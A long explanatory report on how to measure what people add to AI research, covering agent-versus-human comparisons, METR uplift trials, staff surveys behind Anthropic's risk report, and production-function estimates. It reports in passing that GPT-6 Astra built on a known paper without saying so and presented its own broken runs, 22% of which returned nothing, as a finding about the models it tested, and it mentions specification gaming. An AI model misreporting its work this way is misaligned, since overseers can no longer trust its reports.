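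The two newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO in its report. Within months of the paper's publication, the task had come to test recall instead of invention. Still, neither of the newer models matched the human result, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's full text.

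Any study of this kind would benefit from also testing the agent after giving it the paper, because this separates having the idea from carrying it out. If an agent achieved 15% of the human gain alone and 60% with the paper, 45 points of the shortfall would come from not finding the idea and 40 from failing to make it work. A company could then see whether it needed people mainly for their ideas or for getting experiments to succeed. The evaluator should also rerun the paper's original code, in case the published gain is hard for anyone to reproduce.

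### Results nearer to the human standard

Agents come closest to people, and sometimes beat them, where they can measure their own progress many times an hour. In May 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had agents search through training configurations for the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR used for its spending comparison. Kirgis and colleagues list this experiment among the cases where agents beat a human baseline. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable set a new record in a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also improved on an earlier human solution, but mainly by cutting its training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Part of that improvement was easy to find because the human solution trained for longer than necessary.

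These results come from contests in which people had already chosen the goal, written the scoring rule and published years of good solutions for the agents to start from. They provide little evidence about whether the agents could have succeeded without that work. METR adds that it is hard to tell how much human effort each improvement would have taken, and that such reports are biased towards successes. For example, a company that tries agents on twenty problems and announces the three on which they beat people hasn't shown that agents would beat people on a typical problem.

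How much people still matter then depends on how much of AI research resembles a speedrun, and nobody has measured that well. Suppose a ten-week project has four weeks of work with a clear score and six weeks of work without one. If agents do the scored work a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over six weeks. AI as Normal Technology makes this argument in general terms and predicts fast progress in making AI systems more efficient but not in AI research as a whole. But the agents' weakness at open-ended questions will matter much less if companies can keep improving their models mainly by raising scores.

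Epoch AI has also tested agents on a wider range of its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes eleven tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Six models were each given a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task, without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

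How much people still contribute depends on how it is measured, and a score of 65% does not mean they contribute the other 35%. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work, so by the number of finished tasks, people were still responsible for all of the usable output. By working time, they might contribute very little, if an employee could fix in one hour what would take eight hours to do from scratch. Fixing the work can also take some insight, because someone has to notice the error first. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then presented the failures as a finding about the tested models.

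Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Dropping such tasks makes sense in a test of what AI still can't do, but it biases any estimate of what people add. If an evaluator removes each task as soon as AI masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones the organisation needs people for, even after AI has taken over most of the work. The estimate should cover a fixed sample of the organisation's tasks, including those it has already automated. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard.

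### Designing a study and choosing its question

In most of these tests, people supplied the question, but in SnyderBench, Hall and Myers's political science test, the models choose their own. Each model read summaries of 22 of Jim Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. In blind comparisons with Snyder's papers, graders judged separately which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

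The graders preferred the design of GPT-4's proposals only 9% of the time, and models did little better for almost two years. The models of 2026 usually won on design, but not on the value of their questions. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident or rule affects one group but not a similar one, instead of simply comparing states with and without a policy.

The choice of human work puts people at a disadvantage in the comparison of study designs and at an advantage in the comparison of questions. Snyder published many of the papers decades ago, so the models could draw on methods that researchers have developed since. That makes people look worse at design than a political scientist working today would be. But the papers are also highly cited, usually a sign that other researchers found the question worth asking. The models' questions were therefore compared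 with some of the most successful in the field, rather than with those an ordinary researcher might propose.

Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question is a meaningful target, since the human graders did not agree consistently. People may also value a question partly because a person asked it. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result. If the graders' preferences were random, the models would have won about half the comparisons. If the graders didn't know who had written a proposal, they could favour human authors only by recognising their style. A better test would be to fund research on some of the models' questions and some from current researchers, and have political scientists judge the findings.

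### From the gap to what people add

Comparing AI with published research makes people look better than they are, because researchers seldom publish their failures. Suppose that people can answer 30 out of 100 research questions, and that agents can also answer 30, 15 of which are the same. An evaluator who picks questions from finished papers will see only the 30 that people answered. People score 100% on those and agents score 50%, although both are equally successful overall. If a mixed team could answer every question that either group could, it would answer 45. Removing the people would then lose 15 answers, a third of the output, rather than the half that the comparison suggests.

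The evaluator can avoid this by choosing questions when people start work on them and keeping every project in the comparison, including those that people abandon. Choosing questions this early also greatly reduces the risk of leaks, since nobody has found the answer yet. However, the human projects may take a year, and the agents will be out of date by then. If the results are still unpublished, the evaluator can run the newest model on the same questions at the end.

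A few leaked answers can make AI look much better than it is. If agents can answer 20% of new questions but 80% of those whose answers they have seen, they will average 7 right, or 35%, on a test of 20 questions that includes five leaked ones. Excluding the leaked questions solves the problem only if the evaluator finds them all. Replacing them with new ones keeps the sample from shrinking each time a company releases a model.

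Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not measure how well people and AI perform together. If people alone score 80 and AI alone scores 30, the 50-point gap equals the human contribution only when the AI adds nothing to the people's work. If they would score 95 together, removing the people would lower the score by 65 points.

Researchers who write a machine learning paper in 2026 may well use AI for the code, the analysis or the text, so the "human" result may not come from humans alone. The gap between their paper and the AI-only paper is then closer to what humans add to AI, though they will often have used an older model than the one in the test. The evaluator should ask the researchers which models they used and for what, and report the answers with the result. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the AI was compared with humans alone or with humans using AI.

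A third run, in which a person advises the agent, would supply the missing comparison. The TabPFN agent had discarded all its ideas by the fourteenth hour, with more than 100 hours left. A specialist who spent two hours with it then might have told it to look for better data and a seventh idea. The original researchers could not be the advisers, because they already know what works and their advice would give away the answer. The evaluator would need someone of similar ability who had never seen the paper.

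## Trials of AI uplift, and what they leave out

Comparisons with published research usually don't include people and AI working together. Trials of AI uplift do, but they normally compare them with people working without AI and leave out an AI-only arm. These trials are still useful here because they time people on real technical work, and because adding an AI-only arm would let researchers measure the human contribution.

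### The standard trial and the slowdown of 2025

In the standard trial, the same people do some of their tasks with AI and some without. A developer lists upcoming tasks and estimates how long each would take without AI. The organisers then randomly decide whether the developer may use AI on each task, and the developer records the time spent. Because every developer works under both conditions, a few unusually fast developers can't make one condition look better.

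Tasks vary enormously in size, so the analysis has to adjust for that too. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, infers that METR uses an equation of this form:

log T = a + b log E + cA

T is the time the task took, E is the developer's advance estimate of how long it would take without AI, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. AI multiplies the expected time by e^c. If c is −0.2, for example, tasks take about 0.82 times as long, or 18% less time. Including E makes the estimate of AI's effect more precise, because otherwise a few very long tasks that happened to fall in one condition could hide that effect.

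The best-known trial of this kind is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

The developers used the models available from February to June 2025, so the measured slowdown is now out of date. It was also a less general result than many readers assumed. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much the result could change if someone repeated the trial with other developers and projects. If effects vary as much between repeats as they do in medical and economic trials, a repeat could plausibly have found anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. That range depends heavily on the comparison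 with medicine and economics, but even a much narrower one would include both large time savings and large slowdowns. The gap between how much developers believed AI helped and its measured effect has held up better than the slowdown, and it is the main reason to record times instead of asking people how much AI helped.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. They had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

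| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the later intervals are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

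The main problem was that a growing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. These are probably the people who gain most from AI, or at least expect to, so losing them makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who would work without AI for $150 may refuse for $50, so the pay cut probably biased the result in the same direction. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, because the ten developers who came back may have been the least attached to AI of the original sixteen.

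Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 20 hours without AI but only 2 with it. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 6% of the time on 70 of them and 90% on the other 30, and the developer submits only the 70. The measured saving would be 6%, but the saving across all 100 tasks would be about 31%.

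The size of the real bias depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. The first trial gives reason to doubt that they can, but TFD's reanalysis of the follow-up suggests they had some idea. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and about 5% on the others, so the savings were modest even where developers expected the most help. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a bigger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty, so the real difference may be smaller.

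TFD also made a rough correction for the missing work. The whole sample showed a saving of 6%, and the developer who benefited most had an estimated saving of 25%. If half of the developers and tasks were missing, and that half resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour AI. METR's 30–50% is the share of developers who held back at least one task, so far fewer than half of the tasks may have been missing. The saving could still exceed 20%, because the missing tasks might include some that take 2 hours instead of 20, which would be unlike anything TFD found in the sample.

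Some developers also didn't finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If people give up on the tasks that turn out hardest, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is, so the measured speed-up from AI is again too small. Adjusting for the time estimated in advance can't fully correct this, because two tasks may both be estimated at four hours and the developer may abandon the one that would have taken twelve.

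Some developers ran several agents at once, which can bias the result either way. Suppose a developer gives an agent a task, spends 50 minutes on unrelated work, and then checks the agent's code for ten minutes. Recording the full hour makes AI look too slow, because it counts the unrelated work. Recording only the ten minutes may make AI look too fast if the developer also thought about the agent's task during the other 50 or lost time switching between the two.

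Differences in the quality of the work can also bias the measured benefit of AI in either direction. Some developers wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they had AI. The recorded times understate AI's benefit if developers used it to add tests they would otherwise have skipped, and overstate it if they accepted worse code.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. This seems right, because the biases it considers most serious all make the estimated speed-up too small. METR adds that these biases affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error in the estimates. However, the developers missing from the data probably include the heaviest users of AI, and researchers at AI companies may resemble them more than they resemble the developers who stayed.

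Paying more for short, intensive sessions might bring some of these people back. Trials could also assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, so that nobody has a reason to hold back particular tasks. But a developer who dislikes doing half of their work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more. The comparison also becomes less precise because each person works under only one condition.

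### One task, two models

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a note METR published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same task: speeding up a fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model additional training. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active human time.

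Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. There was only one task, so participants could not hold any back. Counting only active human time also excludes the minutes participants spend waiting for an agent.

The 1.8 figure can't be compared directly with the 18% from the follow-up, because the pilot compares two models and the follow-up compares AI with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave them no advantage, they would be 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5. Multiplying the numbers is safe only if both come from the same task and the same kind of people.

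Because the pilot assigned people instead of tasks, differences between people matter far more than in the earlier trials. Suppose a trial has ten people on each model, and people using the same model typically differ in speed by a factor of 1.5. A measured speedup of 1.8 would then have a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 2.6. Quadrupling the number of people would roughly halve the width of that interval, but the result would still apply to only one task.

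That task suits AI unusually well, since a computer can time the script after every change. A different task, such as working out why a training run failed, might give a much smaller figure or a larger one. The 1.8 also depends on measuring time instead of results. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run at first. Teams with the older model get it down to 20 minutes after eight hours, while teams with the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours but only get to 19 by the end. The newer model makes teams 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes only 5% less time to run. The pilot also went through less review than METR's full research posts.

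On the other hand, the pilot may understate how much Anthropic's own researchers gain from Fable 5 if participants used a version with the company's limits on frontier AI research.

A natural experiment found much less benefit from a better model in everyday work. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared how much of their code was merged (accepted into projects) before and after. The switch barely changed the rate at which developers merged code, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article. Five other model upgrades in 2026 also had no reliable effect, but starting to use a coding agent raised the amount of merged code far more than changing models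 did.

Both results can be true. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the developers lost less by going back. Besides writing the code, somebody has to decide what to change, then review and approve the result before it is merged. If a typical change takes ten hours and three of them go to writing code, writing it 1.8 times as fast cuts the total to 8.7 hours, an overall speed-up of only 1.15. A speed-up that small is easy to miss in two and a half weeks of data. Code that does well on an automatic test may also be rejected. In March, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software problems.

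A company that wants to track uplift over time needs more than one task. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed list of about 50 tasks that take a person with current AI an hour on average. Paying engineers to do the whole list would cost about $10,000 for each new model, and paying experts in a field such as AI research would cost perhaps ten times as much. Different engineers should do the tasks each time, because people are faster at a problem they have already solved, whichever model they use.

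The proposal saves money by estimating how long the tasks would take without AI instead of paying people to do them without it. For a simple JavaScript interpreter, which the proposal estimates would take 80 hours to write, this saves two weeks of wages. If the estimates are all 30% too high, every figure for uplift over no AI will also be 30% too high. Comparisons between one model and the next will still be correct because the error cancels out.

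### Old tasks, new tasks and value

A fixed list of tasks also misses that people with better AI choose different work. Some participants in METR's follow-up had already begun to pick tasks that suited their agents. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value, and argues that the three can differ substantially when people change what they do.

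Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and can spend them on experiments, worth 10 points each, or on small analysis tools, worth 3 points each. The team can use at most eight new tools a week.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment | 10 | 8 | 10 points |
| One analysis tool | 10 | 1 | 3 points |

Without AI, building a tool isn't worth the ten hours it takes, so the researcher runs four experiments a week, for 40 points. With AI, the researcher builds eight tools in eight hours and still has time for four experiments, for 64 points.

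Uplift on old tasks measures the speedup on the work the researcher did before AI. Four experiments took 40 hours and now take 32, so the uplift is 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25. Uplift on new tasks measures the speedup on the work the researcher does now. Four experiments and eight tools would have taken 120 hours without AI and take 40 with it, so the uplift is 120 ÷ 40 = 3. Uplift in value compares the value of a week's work with and without AI. The week with AI is worth 64 and the week without it is worth 40, so the uplift is 64 ÷ 40 = 1.6.

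According to PulseAugur's *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks*, METR expects the value-based figure to generally fall between the old-task and new-task figures. The old-task figure understates value because it leaves out work that has only now become worth doing. The new-task figure overstates it because nobody would have spent 80 hours building those tools by hand. With 120 hours and no AI, the researcher would instead have run twelve experiments, worth 120 points.

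Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If one product becomes much cheaper, people buy more of it, and the estimated saving depends on whether economists use the shopping basket from before or after the price fell.

A trial's design determines which of these quantities it comes closest to measuring. Developers who know they may have to work without AI will mostly submit tasks that are bearable without it, so METR's follow-up is probably closer to measuring uplift on old tasks. A trial measures uplift on new tasks if people with AI choose the tasks and their time is compared with how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. Measuring value requires somebody to judge what the work was worth. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) defined value as whatever workers, their team or their leadership would find valuable. This is the quantity a manager cares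 about, but it's much harder to record than hours.

Like any uplift figure, the 1.6 doesn't measure how much would be lost without the researcher. The loss would be 40 of the 64 points if agents could build the tools alone but not run a useful experiment, and all 64 if they could do neither.

### Whether people matter less or more as uplift rises

This ambiguity remains when a company follows uplift over several years. Suppose people and AI now score 60 together on a set of research tasks, and a few models later they score 90. People without AI still score 40, so the uplift has risen from 20 points to 50. Here are two ways it could have happened:

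| | People alone | AI alone | Both | AI uplift | Loss from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Later, people dispensable | 40 | 88 | 90 | 50 | 2 |
| Later, people more valuable | 40 | 30 | 90 | 50 | 60 |

People become dispensable if the new models learn to do the whole job, including the choices that people used to make, but more valuable if the models mainly get better at carrying out those choices. For example, a researcher might need two hours to design an experiment and another eight to code it. If AI cuts the coding to half an hour, the researcher completes four times as many experiments in the same time. Losing the researcher then means losing four times as much research, provided the AI can't design useful experiments itself.

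An ordinary uplift trial would give identical results in both futures, because it never tests the AI alone. Repeating a comparison of the mixed team's score with the AI-only score on the same tasks for each new model would distinguish them. If the gap shrinks, people are becoming dispensable for those tasks, and if it grows, they are becoming more valuable. The AI-only score isn't enough by itself, since it rises in both futures, from 20 to 88 in one and from 20 to 30 in the other.

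On a task like the one in METR's pilot, this comparison would take few resources. Suppose the script initially takes 60 minutes to run, and people with the newer model get it down to 16. The organisers could give the same model the same computing budget and no human help. If it also reached 16 minutes, people would have added nothing to the result. If it only got to 40, they would account for the other 24 minutes of improvement. Running the older model alone would also show whether the human contribution was rising or falling from one model to the next. People might be 1.8 times as fast with the newer model in any of these cases.

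Uplift measured in active human time rises as people do less, which makes the AI-only run especially important. If a task needs eight hours of human work with one model and a five-minute request with its successor, the uplift is a factor of 96. The reason could be that five minutes of expert direction has become extremely productive, or that anyone could have typed the request. An AI-only run, in which the model gets only the original task statement, would show which is closer to the truth.

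Project Fetch, a robotics exercise at Anthropic, is a small example. In its first phase, volunteers without much robotics experience tried to program a robot to fetch a beach ball, and the company emphasised how much AI could help non-experts. Anthropic later had Claude try the exercise itself. Claude moved the robot behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but controlled it too poorly to finish. The volunteers who got that far had failed at the same step, but a researcher with more robotics experience completed it. On that step, only the experienced researcher did better than Claude. The exercise involved few people, and the second phase may have used a newer version of Claude, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

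The choice of participants may move uplift and the human contribution in opposite directions. Suppose AI alone scores 50 on a task. A beginner scores 10 alone and 52 with AI, so the uplift is 42 points and the beginner adds 2 points to what AI scores alone. An expert scores 60 alone and 80 with AI, so the uplift is 20 points and the expert adds 30. A company that ran its trial with beginners would report about twice the uplift it would find with experts, and would miss nearly everything its experts add.

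## Asking researchers in surveys

A survey takes an afternoon, whereas a trial takes weeks and needs people who will do some of their work without AI. METR (2026) has found such people increasingly hard to recruit. A company can also survey its staff about a model that nobody outside has used. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had a further reason to rely on a survey. The model did so well on most of the company's automatic tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out that it could do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic therefore decided this question mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

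Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves them, how much they expect it to speed up AI progress over the next six months, and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Comparing teams' answers could show whether AI is helping safety research less than it helps the training of new models. Most of these questions estimate AI uplift because they ask staff to compare working with AI to working without it, while only the question about the junior researcher asks them to imagine that a person is missing.

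### Faster work or more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It published the results in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

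The speed and value figures can both be right, as they were for the researcher who used AI to build extra analysis tools. Even a few hours a week can produce a large gap between them. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would take 30 times as long by hand. If AI helps with nothing else, the academic works 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast overall, but the website may have little value. In a separate note, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its own staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code, and called this a soft upper limit on their real gain.

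METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own employees reported the smallest increase in value of any group. They know that developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, so they may have been more realistic than other respondents, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined the seven people who answered 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

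The answers also suggest that respondents didn't distinguish between the questions as METR had intended. One value question asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire. The second should produce larger numbers, because four people rarely get as much done in one month as one person does in four, but METR found no clear sign of this. A third question asked what fraction of the value would remain without AI. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should answer about half, but answers to the first and third questions were often inconsistent.

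The sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is consistent with a large gain. But METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries and partly because employers, not employees, get most of the value.

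Anthropic's surveys show what happens when readers don't know the question. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that Anthropic published to describe the model and its tests, put the average productivity gain reported by technical staff at about 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the company for not publishing the wording. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, lists several things that the figure could mean:

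- AI is as useful as having every employee work 4 times as fast at everything, including meetings.
- AI is as useful as having 4 times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken 4 times as long without AI.

The first would be a far larger gain than either of the others. Redwood guessed the true figure on that definition was about 1.55.

The gap between 1.55 and 4 matters because of a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules that Anthropic (2023) has since revised several times. In April 2026, the company clarified that the threshold refers to doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Redwood's rough model assumes that research progress rises with the speed of labour to the power of 0.55, and that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Under these assumptions, AI progress would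 be about 1.75 times as fast if employees worked 4 times as fast, but only about 1.2 times as fast if they worked 1.55 times as fast.

Anthropic also thinks that a gain of 4 times falls short of doubling progress, but it estimates that doubling would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood estimates that it would take about 5.3 times. If staff reported a gain of 6 times with the next model, and meant it in Redwood's first sense, Redwood's estimate would imply that AI progress had more than doubled, while Anthropic's would imply that it was still far from doubling. A better survey can't settle this disagreement, which is about how much research depends on computing power as well as people.

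### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged the risk of a catastrophe from automated research to be very low, based partly on the survey of 16 technical staff about Opus 4.6. The company had asked them whether they thought it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It included people in general research and infrastructure roles because earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of AI.

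According to the model's system card, 11 of the 16 first answered that this was unlikely, 3 that it was likely, and 2 that the model could already replace such a researcher. Some of the five who didn't answer "unlikely" had given other answers that contradicted this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The *Risk Report* then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

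METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the weaknesses of this survey. Besides the small sample, the most serious is that the lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and the result would still have been zero out of 16. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

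The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling out the higher risk level, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Employees might also have felt pressure to give a low-risk answer in the follow-up conversations. METR considers both issues minor. It saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think the pressure was strong.

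Following up with only the five people who gave worrying answers biases the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Some of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the threshold, for example by imagining a senior researcher. Since Anthropic didn't contact them, it could correct mistakes in only one direction. It should have contacted either everybody or a random selection from both groups.

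One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the probability below 50% and one gave no clear answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research.

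Anthropic itself had told METR about the missing answer. By late April, METR expected the company to correct the report on that point, and to add that the survey had covered only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. Neither correction appears in Anthropic's log of changes to its safety policy, last updated on 26 May. A later correction to the February report, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), concerns biological safeguards.

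Even a flawless survey of 16 people would have left a lot of uncertainty. Suppose that Anthropic had chosen them at random from a large staff, that all of them answered candidly, and that none thought the model could replace a junior researcher. If a share p of the whole staff thought it could, the chance of finding nobody who thought so among 16 people would be (1 − p)¹⁶. This chance falls to 5% when

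p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

So the survey would be compatible with up to about 17% of the staff believing that the model could do the job, or 340 people in a staff of 2,000. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 59 respondents without a single yes, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. These figures describe how many employees hold an opinion, not how likely it is to be right.

The follow-up made a bigger difference than the sample size. In their first answers, 5 of 16 employees, or 31%, considered a replacement likely or already possible, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 59%. In the next survey, on Mythos Preview in April, 1 of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months. Anthropic didn't ask anyone to clarify in that survey, though it suspected that the numbers would fall if it did. The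 first answers, 31% and 28%, suggest that opinion hardly changed in the two months between the surveys, but comparing the published zero out of 16 with the later 5 out of 18 could give the impression of a sharp shift.

Even if every employee answered correctly, their answers also wouldn't measure how much humans contribute. A model that does 95% of a junior researcher's work and fails at the rest is not a drop-in replacement, but a team might lose very little by using it instead of hiring someone. METR similarly argues that progress could accelerate enormously without anyone being replaced, if AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

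### Asking about the human contribution directly

A question about the human contribution has to describe the missing human work as precisely as a removal experiment would. For example:

> Imagine that the whole team on the data-filtering project had been away from 1 to 28 November and nobody had replaced them. The agents would have kept the same computing budget and could have made any decision that the team made. How much would the project have achieved in those four weeks, as a percentage of what it did achieve? Give your best estimate, a low figure with a 10% chance of being too high, and a high figure with a 10% chance of being too low.

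If a researcher answers 60%, with a range from 30% to 85%, the estimated human contribution is 40% of the project's output, and probably between 15% and 70%. The form should accept answers above 100%, since people sometimes make the result worse.

If a question names a project and dates, respondents won't each average over a different set of projects, and two people who disagree can find out why. The company should choose the projects at random, because otherwise people will tend to think of one they rescued. Respondents should also read the project's log before they answer. In the first weeks after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, several claims circulated that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company checked, the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or different, and in some cases the model had reliably carried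 out an approach that a person had specified.

Estimates also depend on whether the question is about losing one researcher or all of them. Four researchers may each estimate a 5% loss if only they were absent, but a 60% loss if all four were. A company that wants to know both one person's marginal contribution and the loss from removing everyone should therefore ask about each separately.

A company can test whether the wording affects the answers by asking a random half of the respondents how much the project would have achieved without people and the other half how much it would have lost. If the first group answers 75% on average and the second 45%, the estimated losses are 25% and 45%. The 20-point difference would come from the wording, and neither estimate would deserve much confidence.

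METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity rather than individual researchers, because the former are used to judging whether spending on AI tools is worthwhile. Redwood would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the definitions than from a representative sample, and would like an outside organisation to run the survey. Estimating how many employees hold some belief requires a random sample, but if everyone is estimating the same fact about one project, it is more important that they know the project well.

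Surveying more researchers doesn't remove an error they all share. If individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 16 answers has a standard error of 5 points, and the average of 400 has a standard error of 1 point. But if everyone overestimates the human contribution by 15 points, perhaps because people don't like to think of themselves as dispensable, both averages will be about 15 points too high.

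Only a comparison with measured results can reveal such an error. METR would like to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report then. This would show whether their answers are consistent, but they could overestimate their gains by the same amount both times. A company that splits live projects into a mixed branch and an AI-only branch can run a better test by asking staff beforehand how well the AI-only branch will do, then comparing their forecasts with its measured results. Experts can be wrong about this, as most collaborators on the shadow evaluations were when they predicted that engineering errors would stop the agents.

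Suppose staff predict that removing people will reduce the output of ten such projects by an average of 50%, and the actual average is 30%. The company could then multiply later estimates by 0.6 for similar projects that it can't risk in a trial, so an estimated loss of 40% would become 24%. It should also count how many results fell within the predicted ranges. If staff gave each range an 80% chance of containing the result, but only four of the ten did, they were overconfident, and the company should widen their later ranges. The correction won't last, because a new model can change how well agents work alone before staff notice. The company would therefore need a few new split projects with each major release.

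## Estimating human contribution from company records

AI companies already record how much code their staff produce, how many people they employ, how much computing power each team uses and how fast their models improve. Some also record how people spend their time. These records cost far less than an experiment and don't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity. But they only cover periods when people and AI were working together. To estimate what would have happened without the people or without the AI, an analyst needs a production function, which is a formula relating output to inputs such as human labour, AI labour and computing power, and the choice of formula can affect the estimate more than the records do.

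### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this approach in July to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that it merged 8 times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic had warned that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

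Researchers also do much besides coding. Kwa combined the two kinds of work with the most common production function, called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

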